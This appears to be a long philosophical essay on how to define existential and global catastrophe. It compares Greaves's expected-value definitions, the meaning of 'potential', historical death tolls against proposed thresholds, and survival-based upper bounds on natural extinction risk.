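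Suppose someone spends a few seconds helping a stranger across a road. This changes whom the stranger meets and when, and therefore which children are later conceived. If, a century later, someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe on the ex post definition.

Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong. It doesn't imply that anyone should try to prevent acts of kindness at road crossings, because refusing to help was just as likely to produce a tyrant. Counting only the harm within the event itself would avoid the result, since it would include the deaths in a tsunami but exclude a dictatorship that arises a century after someone crosses a road. This works for ordinary disasters but not for existential ones, because most of what humanity loses by going extinct is the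 future it would have had.

The definition could instead require that the event lead to the loss in a reasonably predictable way. This would exclude the road crossing and still include extinction. But predictability depends on what people could have expected beforehand, so the definition would no longer be purely ex post.

The ex post definition makes it harder to know whether a catastrophe has already happened. Imagine a world dictatorship in its fifth year that seems almost certain to last. If rebels overthrow it in its tenth year, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Nobody in the fifth year can be sure either way. Waiting would settle the question, but it might take until the end of humanity. People can still say that the takeover was probably an existential catastrophe, and they can work to make such takeovers less likely. The uncertainty comes from missing facts, so it doesn't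 show that the definition is unclear.

### A fall in expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed an ex ante definition, which judges an event by what people could expect beforehand. They call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value, like expected loss, is an average weighted by probability, in this case the average value of all possible futures. Greaves specifies the expected value of humanity's future, so that the prospects of distant aliens don't affect whether an event qualifies.

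In symbols, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*(*V*, *p*) − *E*(*V*, *pᶜ*) > *α* × [*E*(*V*, *p*) − *E*(*V*, *pˣ*)].

Here *V* is the value of a future, *p* gives the probabilities before taking *C* into account, and *E*(*V*, *p*) is the expected value. The raised letters are labels, not powers. *pᶜ* gives the probabilities if we suppose that *C* happens, and *pˣ* does the same for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The expected value lost through *C* must be more than a fraction *α* of the loss from extinction. If the future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and *α* is 90 per cent, *C* must reduce the expected value by more than 90.

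Both sides of the formula are differences, so it doesn't matter where the scale of value starts. Adding 1,000 to the value of every outcome, including extinction, doesn't change the result.

The choice of *α* is somewhat arbitrary, like the choice of death thresholds. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. With a 90 per cent cut-off, an event that permanently lowers the value of the future from 100 to 40 doesn't count. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that people who care about the long term should not concentrate only on existential risk, since many actions could affect the future in other ways. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that most of the lasting changes at issue would leave less than a tenth of the future's value, and so would be existential catastrophes. If so, the exact cut-off matters less, but a definition can't establish which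 futures are likely.

### The secret lock-in

The formula doesn't yet specify where the probabilities come from or how to revise them. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly all of a person's evidence supports each possibility. We can't identify extinction as a catastrophe by tracking these probabilities over time and looking for a sudden fall in expected value, because extinction kills the person whose probabilities would have to change. We must instead revise the probabilities by supposing that the event happens, and there are two ways to do this.

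Greaves compares them using a case she calls "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms and reasonably expects to win. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Suppose the public then discovered convincing evidence that the regime was permanent. Most people would say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that the public only learned of it later.

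Let a free future be worth 100, lasting dictatorship 2 and extinction 0. Before the discovery, the public's evidence gives a 10 per cent probability that the regime is permanent. If it isn't, the resistance will win. The expected value is therefore 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2 = 90.2.

The usual way to revise probabilities is conditioning, as in Bayes' theorem. It discards every possible world in which the public makes no discovery and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Convincing evidence of a permanent regime is much more likely to turn up if the regime is permanent, so it is permanent in nearly all the remaining worlds. The expected value falls to about 2, a loss of 98 per cent, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

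Greaves's alternative is counterfactual imaging, which moves all of each possible world's probability to the world that would result if the public found the evidence. The public would learn the truth if the regime is permanent, but if it isn't, the evidence would be misleading and the resistance would still win. The probability of a permanent regime therefore stays at 10 per cent and the expected value stays at 90.2, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

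Conditioning treats the discovery as evidence, while imaging accounts only for what it would cause. Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, but does not cause the money to be there.

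Under imaging, bad news can still be an existential catastrophe if learning it causes enough harm. Suppose the evidence would discourage the resistance so much that its chance of winning fell from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The expected value would then fall to 6.9, a loss of more than 92 per cent. The discovery would therefore be an existential catastrophe, which seems right because people would have lost a future they could otherwise have won.

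Readers raised the same problem in an online discussion of the 2015 report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. One pointed out that if learning that a comet will hit Earth is itself the catastrophe, people could keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks. Under the imaging version, discovering the comet is more likely to be good, since someone might be able to deflect it.

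### Whose evidence?

We can apply an ex ante definition without waiting for the end of humanity, but people with different evidence may get different answers. Suppose that the future is worth 100 just before the secret dictatorship seizes power, and would be worth 2 if the dictatorship were permanent. The public thinks that a takeover by this group would have a 10 per cent chance of being permanent, so on their evidence the expected value given a takeover is 90.2. An engineer who built the dictators' AI knows that they could never be removed, so on her evidence it is 2. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe relative to her evidence but not relative to the public's.

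Greaves accepts that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on who is evaluating it, and suggests that one might also use the evidence of humanity as a whole. As with the rattlesnake in the mailbox, the answer is clear only if people say whose evidence they are using.

Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how people describe it. If the public evaluates "this group takes over and can never be removed" instead of "this group takes over", the expected value falls to 2 for them as well. The longer description specifies that the takeover is permanent, which people would otherwise have to judge from the evidence. A forecaster should say which description she means, because the public would call only the longer one an existential catastrophe.

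A different difficulty arises when people already know about the catastrophe. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023 a historian asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Her probabilities already take it into account, so the expected value of the future is 2 both before and after she supposes that it happened. The formula therefore shows no loss, even though nothing worse has ever happened. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes".

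The historian can solve this problem by using the evidence that people had just before the takeover. The word "was" in her question arguably implies that she should. Greaves also compares the problem with that of old evidence in the philosophy of science. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Scientists counted this in the theory's favour, but it's hard to see how a fact they were already certain of could raise the theory's probability. Greaves thinks there must be an adequate answer to the problem of old evidence, and that a similar answer would work for catastrophes. This is reasonable, but without that answer, the historian is better off stating the date of the evidence she is using.

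### Objective chances

Another version uses objective chances, the probabilities that events have regardless of what anyone believes, instead of personal evidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had these in mind, and one of them explained in the online discussion that they chose objective probabilities so that a discovery would not count as a catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship has almost no chance of ending, even if nobody knows it, so finding this out doesn't lower the chance.

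Because chances change as the world changes, Greaves can compare them at an earlier time (*p₁*) and a later time (*p₂*) without supposing anything. On this version, an existential catastrophe happens between the two times if

*E*(*V*, *p₁*) − *E*(*V*, *p₂*) > *α* × [*E*(*V*, *p₁*) − *E*(*V*, *p₁ˣ*)].

Old catastrophes are no longer a problem, because the historian can compare the chances before and after 2010.

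It is unclear what these chances are. If the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a chance of 1 at every moment, so expected value would never change and no existential catastrophe could happen. Greaves suggests using the chances that appear in less fundamental theories. For example, people say that a fair coin has a chance of one half of landing heads, even though physics might fix the result. Similarly, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

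But there are many such theories, from chemistry to political science, and they may assign different chances to the same event. A political scientist who knows only that two nuclear powers are in a crisis will give one figure, and a psychologist who knows both leaders' temperaments may give another. Imagining repetitions of the crisis has the same problem. Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities for this reason. The author who took part in the online discussion roughly described objective probability as something like an average of what many hypothetical observers would think. One reader doubted that averaging subjective opinions could produce anything objective. The account would also need a rule for choosing the observers.

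The version based on chances does have an advantage for slow disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a sudden, decisive catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually cross critical thresholds. Suppose that each decade's troubles remove 30 per cent of the remaining expected value. No single decade comes close to a 90 per cent loss, but after a century only 2.8 per cent of the original expected value is left. Comparing the start of the century with its end identifies a catastrophe that has no obvious date. The analyst must state the period as well as the cut-off, because the result depends on whether the comparison covers a decade or a century.

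### What "potential" could mean

Most of the literature uses potential instead of expected value. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers cases where intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or permanently loses most of its "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that his word "humanity" isn't meant to exclude the value of animals or the environment. In a 2019 talk, Ord gave two examples besides extinction: a "world in ruins", where civilisation has collapsed and can never return, and a "world in chains" under an unending totalitarian regime.

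Greaves tests three meanings of "potential" on a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. The regime will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. Let the expected future before the takeover be worth 100, extinction 0 and lasting dictatorship 2, and suppose that an escape would restore the original prospects. The expected value after the takeover is

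0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

Now suppose that the best possible future is worth 1,000, and that humanity could expect 500 if everyone always acted as well as possible.

| Meaning of "potential" | Before the takeover | After it | Has more than 90 per cent gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best future still possible | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as possible | 500 | About 500 | No |
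| Expected value | 100 | 2.98 | Yes |

The best possible future is unchanged because people might still escape and reach it. Greaves also doubts that any event makes a good future strictly impossible. Physics allows a random fluctuation to reassemble even an extinct humanity, atom by atom, though the chance is extremely small. If "potential" means the best possible future, then, it might never fall. Ignoring such remote possibilities would mean using probabilities to decide which futures count.

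The second meaning fails because the best course of action for humanity would include the dictators resigning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) mentions this meaning as a way to account for how difficult each future is to reach. Greaves objects that many feared catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because humanity won't act well. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that saying so is less confusing.

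Cotton-Barratt and Ord used a similar dictatorship to criticise Bostrom's definition. If the dictatorship isn't an existential catastrophe, the definition omits the kind of event people want to avoid. If it is one, and people later escape, the loss of potential was not permanent. Under an ex ante definition, the takeover was a catastrophe when it happened, even if people later escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape, which raises the expected value from 2.98 back to 100, an "existential eucatastrophe". They took the word from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn in fairy tales. They think the origin of life may have been a real example.

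They also say that losing the last hope of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, but whether it would be depends on the values assigned. Here the expected value would fall from 2.98 to 2, a loss of only about a third. If life under the dictatorship were worth 0.1 instead of 2, the expected value would fall from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of just over 90 per cent.

Ord deliberately left "potential" less precise, and his term has some merit. If an event guaranteed humanity a future worth 95 but ruled out anything better, the expected value might fall by only 5 per cent, from 100 to 95, while the value of the best possible future fell from 1,000 to 95. In *The Precipice*, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord says that merely locking in the present state of civilisation could be an existential catastrophe, and compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may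 not suffer, but she loses most of what she could have become. Expected value captures this loss only if people had good reason to expect much more than they have now.

Expected value can also lead to a surprising result when most of the value comes from a small chance. Suppose humanity has a one in 1,000 chance of settling the galaxy, worth a million, and will otherwise have a future worth 100. The expected value is about 1,100. If settlement becomes impossible, 91 per cent of that is lost, although people will almost certainly live as they would have otherwise. A reader in the 2015 discussion doubted that such an event was a catastrophe, and another replied that this was the kind of loss Bostrom had in mind. Both have a point, because the loss is enormous on the stated values, but few people outside this literature would recognise it as a catastrophe.

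### How long is permanent?

Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent, because of another imaginary case. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value would be as great as from extinction, so the formula without this condition would count the case as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to exclude it because the real dangers that worry people all lower the value of the whole future, not just one period of it. Her final definition is "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", with evidential probabilities that people revise by imaging.

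Torres thinks "permanent" is too strong. If a disaster cripples civilisation for a billion years and people then recover, the damage was not permanent, but it is hard to see why such a late recovery should matter so much. The word may also bring back the ex post problem, because nobody can know that a loss is permanent until the end.

A footnote in Greaves's survey suggests a way to avoid this. For every later date, we can ask how much expected value has been lost from that date onwards, using the probabilities available at the time of the event, without waiting to see what happens. The tortured victims no longer count after 2200, because the future from then on is normal. The dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape counts, because its expected future is poor from every later date. Torres's billion-year disaster still doesn't count if recovery was certain from the start. Anyone who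 disagrees can replace "permanent" with a period, such as a million years, but this would be as arbitrary as *α*.

### Can the definition leave out values?

Every definition since the one based on extinction uses the word "value", and people value different things. In the online discussion, one reader called the word "opaque, slippery" and suggested that Christians might have to regard proof that their religion was a hoax as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately left "value" open to mean whatever people care about. The word "potential" doesn't avoid the problem, because people can disagree about humanity's potential in ways no fact could settle. Torres points out that a transhumanist, who wants technology to take people beyond their present biology, may think that potential lies in ever greater knowledge and wealth, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it lies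 in a return to hunting and gathering.

In another of Torres's cases, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, become far more intelligent than people, destroy humanity and then build a flourishing civilisation across the universe. Bostrom's definition seems to imply that this is not an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, on a transhumanist view, fulfilled its potential. Greaves says that replacement by other intelligent, sentient beings "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". Torres wants to count this case as one, and proposes to consider the fate of "our current population or any future population that we care about". The result then depends on whom "we" care about, and people may disagree about whether that includes the machines.

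The formula fails under some moral views. A few philosophers think that early human extinction would be good, because of what people do to animals. For them the expected future might be worth −50 and extinction 0. With *α* at 90 per cent, an event qualifies as an existential catastrophe if the expected value lost is more than −45. An event that changes nothing loses 0, which is more than −45, so it qualifies. Greaves warns that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, and that anyone who denies this needs a different benchmark.

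A purely descriptive definition, which uses no words such as "good" or "value", would avoid these disputes. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested, in correspondence, that this might have advantages. Scientists could use it in settings that discourage value judgements, and people with different values could agree on whether an event had happened. Greaves is not persuaded, because people who agree on a description will still disagree about how bad the event is, and it's unclear why that disagreement would be easier. The only descriptive definition she knows of is the one based on premature extinction, which omits the permanent dictatorship and the ruined world. Even that definition depends partly on values, since somebody has to decide how early is premature.

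Scientists can avoid most of the trouble by using both kinds of definition. They can use values to decide which outcomes deserve study, and then describe each outcome in terms that don't mention value.

### A family of endpoints

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of three endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people have permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilisation, though some may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost all meaningful influence over its long-term direction and any realistic way to regain it, even if people remain numerous and rich.

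They keep each endpoint separate from its probability, so a low chance of survival doesn't count as extinction, nor a low chance of recovery as irreversible collapse. On Greaves's definition, the dictatorship with the escape hatch is already an existential catastrophe. On theirs, it has a 99 per cent chance of ending in permanent disempowerment, which has not yet happened if the escape route is realistic. The "probability of existential catastrophe" that a forecaster reports will therefore depend on which definition she uses, even when the facts about the dictatorship are not in dispute.

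Each endpoint also needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI system could destroy the world's institutions does not establish that the survivors could never rebuild them, and even a permanent collapse would not necessarily kill everyone. The chance of avoiding two endpoints depends on how likely they are to happen together. If there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disempowerment, the chance of avoiding both could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives 56 per cent, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent.

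The three endpoints are easier to recognise than a loss of expected value, but they are not purely descriptive. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that it is a value judgement which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. They also assume that biological extinction would end humanity's prospects, and say that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

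Some outcomes fall outside all three endpoints. Ord describes worlds that "forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice". One example would be a free and prosperous civilisation that lasts for a billion years and relies on the labour of machines that suffer terribly, without anyone ever realising it. Humanity has not died out, civilisation has not collapsed, and people still control their future. An analyst could add a fourth endpoint for lasting, unrecognised harm, but she would have to decide what counts as harm, and the people in that world would say there was none.

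## What can past disasters settle about the meaning of "catastrophe"?

Greaves and Torres test their definitions on imaginary dictators and extremists, but most people learned the word "catastrophe" from real disasters. A child learns "bird" in a similar way, from pigeons and robins rather than from a definition. Speakers agree about the clear cases and then extend the word to whatever resembles them. If someone denied that the Black Death was a catastrophe, listeners would suspect that he misunderstood the word rather than that he disagreed with them about the history.

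Clear cases are a good check on a proposed definition. A definition that excludes the Black Death has probably changed the subject, as Strawson feared. But the cases can't single out one definition, because events resemble one another in many ways. The Black Death and the Second World War both killed tens of millions of people. Chernobyl killed far fewer, but it drove more than 300,000 people from their homes and left land unusable for decades. Whether it is a doubtful case or a clear one depends on whether we compare events by the number of deaths or by the loss of places where people lived.

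Past cases are an even weaker guide to disasters larger than any on record. Catastrophe could be defined as "at least a tenth of humanity dies" or as "at least a tenth of humanity dies and the survivors rebuild". The second definition is absurd because it leaves out extinction. But both classify every disaster in recorded history the same way, because there have always been survivors and they have always rebuilt. No historical example could distinguish the two definitions, and people reject the second because of what they care about.

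### Six disasters and four thresholds

Death tolls are uncertain even for famous disasters. For the Black Death, Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, settles on about 10 per cent of humanity and cites a range of 5 to 15 per cent. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, uses a figure of 122 million deaths among 450 million people, or 27 per cent. Nick Beckstead, in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), gives 17 to 45 per cent. The table combines their figures for the plague, the 1918 influenza and the war. For COVID-19 it adds the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which *For the Good of the Globe* reports. (Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected in normal years.)

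| Disaster | Deaths | Range of estimates | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 45 million | 20 to 200 million | 5 to 45 per cent |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.5 million | 17.5 to 100 million | 0.9 to 5.3 per cent |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70 million | 40 to 85 million | 2 to 4 per cent |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months | Up to 60,000, with projected cancers | At most 0.001 per cent |
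| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | 230,000 | 220,000 to 280,000 | 0.004 per cent |
| COVID-19, to April 2022 | 15 million by the end of 2021 | 6 to 20 million | 0.08 to 0.26 per cent |

The next table applies four of the thresholds that scholars have proposed for a global catastrophe.

| Disaster | More than 10,000 deaths | At least 10 million deaths | At least 10 per cent of humanity | At least 25 per cent of humanity |
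|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Influenza | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second World War | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chernobyl | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| Tsunami | Yes | No | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Uncertain | No | No |

The Black Death's global death toll is uncertain because there are hardly any records from Asia, where more than half of humanity lived. Fabiano estimates the total region by region. A third of all Europeans made up 5.5 per cent of the world's population. If the Middle East and North Africa also lost a third, that adds 1.5 per cent. If China lost people at half Europe's rate, that adds another 3 per cent, bringing the total to 10. Without the guess about China, the total is 7 per cent, which is below the threshold. The 10 per cent definition leaves some room for this uncertainty, since the version ScienceAlert quotes requires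 the deaths of "approximately a tenth" of the population, or a comparable impact.

Whether COVID-19 qualifies depends on which deaths are counted. Governments had reported about 6 million by April 2022, below the 10 million threshold, but estimates of excess deaths are well above it. The emergency planner's revised definition also requires the deaths to fall within twelve months. Fifteen million deaths over two years average 7.5 million a year, so the pandemic meets that definition only if 10 million of them fell within a single twelve-month period.

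The range of estimates for Chernobyl is wide because many of the projected cancers come from very small doses of radiation, the subject of Weinberg's mouse example. Better archives might narrow the range for the Black Death, but not for Chernobyl.

### Has there ever been a global catastrophe?

*On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, 2017) describes a seemingly historical dispute. Some scholars hold that epidemics are the only global catastrophes on record, while others hold that not even epidemics qualify.

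*Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), a magazine article, counts the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, which reached Constantinople in 542, as the only two events of the past two millennia that killed about a tenth of humanity. In GiveWell's post, Beckstead considers events that kill "hundreds of millions of people" and finds essentially no precedent for them.

His own list includes the Black Death, at 75 to 200 million deaths, which is arguably one precedent if the toll was near the top of that range. Adjusting "hundreds of millions" for population size gives several. A disaster that killed the same share of the world's population as the Second World War would kill about 250 million people today, and one that killed the same share as the Black Death would kill about 1.4 billion, even using his lowest figure. So part of the disagreement comes from the choice between a fixed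 number of deaths and a share of the population.

The rest of the definition depends on what the word is for. Beckstead reports that his organisation's programme on catastrophic risks defined them as bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. Two historians might agree that the Black Death killed 10 per cent of humanity and that Europe recovered and later industrialised, yet disagree about whether it was a global catastrophe, because one defines the term as the death of a tenth of humanity and the other requires lasting damage to humanity's course. More evidence from the fourteenth century would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about what happened. They are using one word with two meanings, the problem described by Kaplan's first theorem.

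Once the historians have clarified their terms, the second still has to know how the world would have developed without the plague, which nobody can test. Beckstead thinks that past disasters mostly did not endanger progress. But he adds that the Second World War might have had a worse outcome, and that the Black Death came before progress became rapid, so it had less to disrupt. The second historian's definition is closer to what worries people about the future, but it is much harder to apply to the past than the first historian's.

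The Plague of Justinian shows that even a death toll given as a share of humanity can be ambiguous. Steinhardt puts it at 15 per cent, and Fabiano at between 0.6 and 4.4 per cent. Much of the gap comes from the denominator. Steinhardt divides 39 million deaths by the 261 million people alive when the plague began. Fabiano treats the plague as the start of a pandemic that lasted two centuries, and divides by all the people born during that time, about 4.5 billion. On that basis, even 50 million deaths are only about 1 per cent. A definition that uses a percentage must therefore specify the denominator, especially for slow disasters.

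Palmer and colleagues want more specific definitions of catastrophe. They discuss one from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which describes a biological catastrophe as a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together cannot control. They complain that the Center does not firmly say which past events qualify, so readers can't check the definition against clear cases. They also doubt that the event has to be sudden, since several smaller outbreaks in a row could do as much damage. They don't think deaths are the best measure either, because a disease that disabled people for years might do more harm than one that killed them.

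### Two hundred thousand years of survival

The absence of past disasters is also evidence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes is *μ* in every year, then by the formula for repeated risks of ruin, the chance of surviving *t* years is about e^(−*μt*).

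If the yearly chance were 1 in 14,000, *μt* would be 200,000/14,000, or about 14.3, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−14.3), or about 6 in 10 million. Either our ancestors were extremely lucky or the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10 per cent, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one.

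These numbers are upper bounds, which the true probability should not exceed. The record would look the same if the true rate were one in a billion. The bounds cover all natural causes together, including unknown ones, because an unknown hazard would have killed our ancestors just as a known one would. They therefore already include Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

The 6 in 10 million is the chance of surviving 200,000 years if the yearly rate were 1 in 14,000. The probability that the rate is that high also depends on what someone believed beforehand, but the record is long enough to overcome most starting opinions. A pessimist might begin 99 per cent confident that the rate is 1 in 14,000 and give the other 1 per cent to a rate of one in a million, at which the chance of surviving 200,000 years is 82 per cent. After applying Bayes' theorem, she should give the higher rate a probability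 of less than 1 in 10,000. The analyst's record of only 500 reactor-years was far too short to overcome most starting opinions.

The calculation assumes a constant risk, but if the risk varied, the bound applies to its average over the whole period. The bound still holds today for natural risks that have stayed the same or fallen since. It fails for risks that have risen, and it doesn't cover risks that didn't exist during that period. If nuclear weapons had caused a 1 in 100 chance of extinction in each of the 81 years they have existed, the chance of surviving this long would be 44 per cent, so our survival is only weak evidence against even a risk that high. A long natural record can bound the danger of a new technology only where natural processes have already produced similar conditions, as physicists argue cosmic rays have for particle colliders.

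Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that the new risks are probably larger than the natural ones, though they admit that this claim is much more speculative. They take the lower of President Kennedy's odds of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. That gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction for the year, more than four times their highest bound on natural risk. The comparison depends on the one in 1,000 figure, which is an assumption.

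### What survivors cannot see

Nobody can find their own species' extinction in the historical record. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, warn that this undermines arguments that catastrophe is unlikely because we have survived so far. If intelligent observers take 4.6 billion years to evolve, any who check will find that their planet has lasted that long, even if most planets are sterilised every thousand years.

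The same effect could hide near-extinctions. Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life, each with a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption that kills all intelligent life nine times out of ten. Five hundred planets have the eruption, and intelligent life survives on 50 of them. It also survives on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets still have observers. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, although half of all the planets had one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers.

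The bias can also affect the size of the disasters people find. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) considers the asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago and argues that only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to human beings. If so, people should expect to find an impact of about that size in their past, no matter how common larger ones are elsewhere.

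Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. We can illustrate his argument with the same planets by comparing the theory that an eruption has a 50 per cent chance with the theory that it has a 5 per cent chance.

| | If the chance is 50 per cent | If the chance is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that keep their inhabitants | 55 per cent | 95.5 per cent |
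| Inhabited planets with a quiet past | 91 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| All planets that are inhabited with a quiet past | 50 per cent | 95 per cent |

Survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, because it is much more likely if they are (first row). Given survival, a quiet past adds almost no further evidence, because most survivors have one on either theory (second row). Multiplying the two rows gives the chance that no eruption happened (third row), which is the same figure one would use if one ignored observer selection.

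This seems right to me as far as ordinary evidence goes. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen firing at him could not have observed his own death, but he still has strong reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

The reply is less secure if the universe contains very many planets and each person should reason as if she might have been any of the survivors. Some people would then survive under either theory, so survival would not favour one over the other. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should reason that way.

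Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that selection could matter and calculate how much. In their simplest model, early humans become able to study their own past through a single chance step that could happen at any time. Suppose this step normally takes a million years, while extinction normally comes within a thousand. The few lineages that take the step before going extinct will do so early, so they will see a history of only about 1,000 years. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against frequent extinction. The bound of 1 in 87,000 rises by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

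The bound fails only if the step could not have happened early. If observers always needed 200,000 years to emerge, every observer would find a history at least that long, and we could learn nothing from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible because cultural change depends on chance. They point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

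They also look at evidence that depends less on humans having survived. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is about 1.8 per million species-years, far below their bound, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. Other apes provide evidence about the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which one hypothesis holds left only about 1,000 people alive. Human observers could have existed whether or not chimpanzees and gorillas nearly died out, yet most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that recent evidence makes a near-extinction of humans at Toba unlikely.

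### Whose survival?

Seth Baum's objection is different. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise it, the survival bound does not account for how old natural threats interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A violent solar storm would have done almost nothing to people who lived by hunting, but today it could shut down power grids across a continent. The explosion of a small asteroid might once have flattened an empty forest, but now an officer could mistake it for a nuclear attack and order a response. Baum rejects a sharp division between natural and human-caused risks because the harm from a natural hazard depends so much on how people live.

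Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that such mixed cases exist, but reply that if modern conditions push a natural risk to more than twice the bound, most of that risk comes from the modern conditions. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts the extra danger as human-caused, and Baum doesn't want to separate natural from human-caused risk. Someone deciding whether to protect power grids from solar storms needs to know the total risk from both sources.

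Baum is also concerned with the collapse of civilisation, for which the record is much shorter. The table gives the yearly risk at which the chance of surviving this long would have been 10 per cent. The first two rows are Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' figures for extinction, and the others apply their formula to a worldwide collapse.

| What has survived | For how long | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
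| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 |
| Civilisation in any form | 10,000 years | 1 in 4,300 |
| Industrial civilisation | 250 years | 1 in 110 |

Every row uses the same formula. The bound becomes 8,000 times weaker because the analyst has chosen a different comparison class, the set of past cases she treats as relevant to the present one. Industrial civilisation is the class most similar to the present, but it has the shortest history.

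The same choice affects base rates, the frequencies that forecasters take from past cases. Steinhardt lists 17 wars, famines and epidemics that each killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than about a decade. Eleven began after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Counting all 17, the earliest of which was in 230 BC, gives less than 1 per cent. The first half of the twentieth century had four, or 8 per cent a year, and the list has none since 1950. He suspects that missing records explain some of the differences, since historians know much less about famines in the year 800 than in 1900. The list also depends on which death tolls are used. If the 1918 influenza killed 17.5 million people, that was 0.9 per cent of humanity, too few for the list.

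Steinhardt puts the rate of disasters that kill 10 per cent of humanity at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years. None of his events since 1500 came close to that size, so he extrapolates from smaller disasters, among which a death toll ten times as large is about a tenth as frequent. It is uncertain whether this pattern continues that far, and it would be a poor guide to extinction, for which there are no human cases.

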